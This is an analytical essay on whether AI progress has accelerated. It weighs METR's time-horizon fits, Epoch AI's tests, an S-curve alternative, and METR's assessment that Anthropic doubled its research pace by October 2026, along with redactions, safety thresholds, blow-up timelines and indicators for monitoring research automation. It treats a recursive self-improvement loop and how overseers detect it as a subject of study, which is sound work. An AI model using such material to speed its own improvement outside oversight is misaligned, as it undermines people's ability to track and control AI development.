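Observers have reported faster AI progress three times since 2024. The pace rose when reasoning models appeared in 2024, capability jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Only the last is good evidence of a feedback loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that speedup about 13 months after the trend began to rise, and most of the evidence is not public.

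### The speed-up of 2024

To estimate how long a task each model can complete, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a task takes a human expert, p is the model's chance of completing it, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its time horizon. From 2019 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's later estimate puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, which means growth of 16-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

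This comparison is based on few models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. Ten date from 2024 onward. The older trend covers almost five years with the five models from before 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more systematically. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, on four measures: METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, starting with as few as four or five points, and scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. Because the curves had to predict new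 models, a flexible curve gained no advantage from fitting noise in the past data.

On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, but it might not show a real change, because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and its data begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

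OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Epoch AI published its comparison 19 months later. Epoch AI links the speed-up to several changes that came at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. None of these changes required AI to do research, so the 2024 speed-up is not evidence of a feedback loop. The speed-up was strongest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to give better ones.

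Epoch AI could reject a steady trend on three measures, but several accelerating curves predicted each measure about as well as two straight lines with a single increase in slope. An observer in April 2026 could therefore tell that the pace had risen since 2023, but not whether it had risen once or was still rising.

### An S-curve through the same models

Ge and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted an S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off, to the task lengths of the 15 leading models. The fit put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so the fit implied that task length would soon level off at about double its mid-2025 value.

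The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential curve, but the comparison is biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to task lengths in ordinary units of time, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of those lengths. In ordinary units, the newest few models dominate the result, because a small percentage error on a task of several hours outweighs a large one on a task of seconds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different errors.

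They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their model, task length is the product of a base ability and a reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-curve. While one levels off, the other can keep the product growing, so a series of separate inventions can look like a single exponential trend. In their fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. Growth would then continue only if someone found a new source of progress.

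The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were improving fast at skills useful for AI research, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Ge and colleagues had offered their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast of its own. They were right about that fragility, because in February 2026 data on the same 15 models fit both a plateau and continued exponential growth.

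Some apparent accelerations come from a change in the mix of companies being measured. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company's own growth rate increased. It would then level off at the rate of the fastest-growing company, so this kind of growth would have no blow-up date.

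### Who made Claude Mythos better?

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos scored far above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, and Mythos also belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, which had been the company's largest. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code by then, so an observer looking for a feedback loop could easily have taken the jump as the first sign of one.

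If Mythos was a single improvement made by people, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher level, whereas if AI had begun to speed up research, they should improve faster than before. An observer could not tell which was true from Mythos alone and had to wait for its successors.

For months, evidence from public models did not settle whether AI progress had sped up more generally or had only jumped once, at Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that this evidence could still fit a single jump, but argues that evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models rules it out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop. When Anthropic released a Haiku model, it estimated that the pace was about 1.7 times the old one, and METR's estimate with newer internal models was 1.9.

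AI progress may have both jumped and moved onto a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. Under this reading, human research produced the jump, and AI could have produced much of the acceleration afterwards. The loop would then have begun in spring 2026, about half a year after the date where METR's analysis splits the old trend from the new one.

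### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Until then, the public had depended mainly on the AI companies themselves for such information, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

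Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. The team would not have been surprised if the pace had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the test questions are. With other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well.

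The estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The new trend also depends on only a few models. METR's graph includes at least three unreleased models, and dprkay suggests that two of them are versions of models Anthropic did release. Each differs from its released version by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the new pace. Such pairs add little independent evidence that the slope has changed.

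METR had further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe where a redaction mattered, but it could not show the data. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The public graph makes some acceleration since October 2025 likely, but confidence in a doubling depends partly on trusting METR.

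METR's report came about 13 months after the pace changed. Li and colleagues describe an ideal observer who knows the old pace and sees every small improvement. This observer would raise the alarm after 6.6 months on average, when the pace had risen 1.7-fold. METR took nearly twice as long, although it had far better access than any other outsider. However, the feedback loop may have started later than October 2025. If AI began to raise the pace only in spring 2026, METR's delay was about six months.

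### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed.

Staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This does not contradict a merely doubled pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace:

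1. Capability depends on software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, effective labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes more help still, perhaps tenfold in all.

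The result is close to what staff reported, but that match is only weak support for it. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that people misjudged AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Cotra's tenfold figure also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

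labour^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45

With these exponents, doubling software progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling the labour is enough if experimental computing power also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect of AI, since AI's help may have been the reason to buy the extra computing power. It still matters for any prediction, because better software can add automated researchers within days, while extra chips cost money and take time to make. An acceleration that depends on both could slow when the supply of chips does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis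 of possible bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic's risk reports disclosed

The public could have learned earlier from Anthropic's risk reports, which assess, among other things, whether AI is automating the company's research. METR reviewed the February 2026 report and found its evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". It also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model in question was released.

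METR recommended better surveys and more indicators that could change before capability does. Anthropic already had some of these indicators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company monitored its research for signs of acceleration, but Anthropic did not publish that monitoring.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relates that the August report described AI research at Anthropic as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under twice as fast. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but also found a pace above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. "Not yet twice" was therefore accurate but gave readers little idea of how close to two the estimate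 was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility almost four months later.

Outside forecasters had not expected METR's assessment. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose group wrote *AI 2027*, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that rate by November at under 4%.

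### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it might be about to meet this threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it declared the threshold met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

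A threshold based on what a company expects can give an alarm sooner, because the company need not wait for enough new models to establish a trend. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can test a forecast only by waiting or by seeing the confidential data behind it, whereas they can test a claim about current models against those models' scores. Nobody knows how often such an alarm would be false.

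### Why a doubled pace does not date the blow-up

Under the 1/m rule, half the time to the blow-up has passed when the pace has doubled. If the loop began in October 2025 and doubled the pace in a year, the blow-up would come around October 2027, and progress would reach ten times its starting pace about ten weeks earlier. Cotra similarly writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

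The result depends heavily on how one reads METR's findings. The calculations below are the author's own. They assume that the acceleration began in October 2025 and count from October 2026.

| Pace in October 2026, relative to the old pace | Months to the blow-up |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times and rising | 40 |
| 1.7 times and rising, counting only AI's contribution | 17 |
| 2 times and rising | 12 |
| 3 times and rising | 6 |
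| 1.9 times on average over the year, and rising throughout | 4 |
| 2 times after a single increase | none |

The four-month case arises because the rule uses the current pace, while the slope of Anthropic's index is an average over a year. Hyperbolic growth that averaged 1.9 times the old pace over the year would end it at 4.3 times. METR's team put the October pace at about twice the old pace, which makes 4.3 unlikely. If the pace was about double both on average and at the end of the year, it must have risen early and then stayed roughly level, which resembles a single increase more than a hyperbola.

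The starting date is just as uncertain. In one scenario, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold by May 2026 and 1.7-fold by November. Under the basic equation, the reciprocal of the pace falls at a constant rate, so with these two values it would reach zero in January 2028.

There is also no evidence that the basic equation applies. People still directed most of Anthropic's research, and part of the acceleration came from hiring and perhaps from computing power. A fixed training time would rule out a blow-up. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended research could be slower. The rule shows how little time would remain if the loop followed the equation, but a doubled pace doesn't prove that it does.

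Lifland and colleagues forecast a finite extreme instead, the point at which a company would do better with only its automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Even the method that continues the recent pace with no further acceleration gives a date by the end of 2027. These forecasts depend on a guess about how far current models are from that level, but not on a mathematical blow-up.

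### Indicators inside the companies

Benchmark scores change only after research has succeeded and a company has trained a model. They also become less useful as AI improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by early 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that research skills are getting harder to measure. Changes in how companies do research could appear earlier.

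*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this automation. A company could compile several of them from its own records. One is how it divides its computing power among research activities, since a larger share should go to running AI agents as automation spreads. Another is the share of research spending that goes on computing power, which should rise as AI replaces labour. Both can also change for other reasons, such as higher chip prices, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend combining several metrics.

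Records of how researchers spend their time would come closest to measuring the human share of the work. Collecting them would require time-tracking software and raise privacy concerns. Surveys are easier but share the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI are more objective but become harder to run. When METR repeated its 2025 experiment, it could no longer reliably measure how long tasks took developers who ran several AI agents at once.

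OpenAI and Anthropic published data on research automation in September 2026. Anthropic's data showed AI's share of the company's research rising from March to August. Employees could have seen the rise as it happened, but the public learned of it only in September, about six months after it started. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027. His extrapolation assumes that the hardest tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

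OpenAI's mid-August ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays reached the public about a month later. The ratio measures only activity, but other figures OpenAI reported can help show whether agents are also doing more useful work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists such figures, including the speed of experiments and how often agents succeed or need human help on tasks of different lengths. If agents need less help on increasingly long tasks, people are probably limiting the pace of progress less.

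Neither company has proposed a threshold for these metrics that would trigger limits on its research, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues do not set one either. Without a threshold, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, and a company does not have to act however high the metrics rise.

The table compares the indicators most directly connected to the feedback loop.

| Indicator | Who can see it first | When outsiders learn of it |
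|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | The company | After one to six months, in Anthropic's September data |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | The company | After about one month, in OpenAI's September data |
| Generation time | The company | When it releases a model, or never if the model stays internal |
| Returns to research effort | Nobody directly | When researchers have enough past data to estimate them |

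The time between model generations would help show whether a fixed delay still limits the loop. Release dates measure this poorly, because a company may use an unreleased model for months to help develop the next one. METR obtained a better measure at Anthropic, the date when most employees could first use each model. If outsiders had these dates for every leading company, they could see whether new generations were arriving faster, though each new interval would add only one data point.

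Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments collect this information through confidential reporting and, where necessary, publish only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with the uses of computing power, its share of research spending and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Independent groups can estimate staff numbers and the uses of computing power from public sources, but with less detail.

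The returns to research effort are the most informative quantity and the hardest to observe. Estimating them requires separating the effects of labour from those of computing power, and METR and Tadepalli disagree about how to do this. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment with randomised computing budgets. A large AI company is best placed to run it, and outsiders would depend on that company to publish the result.
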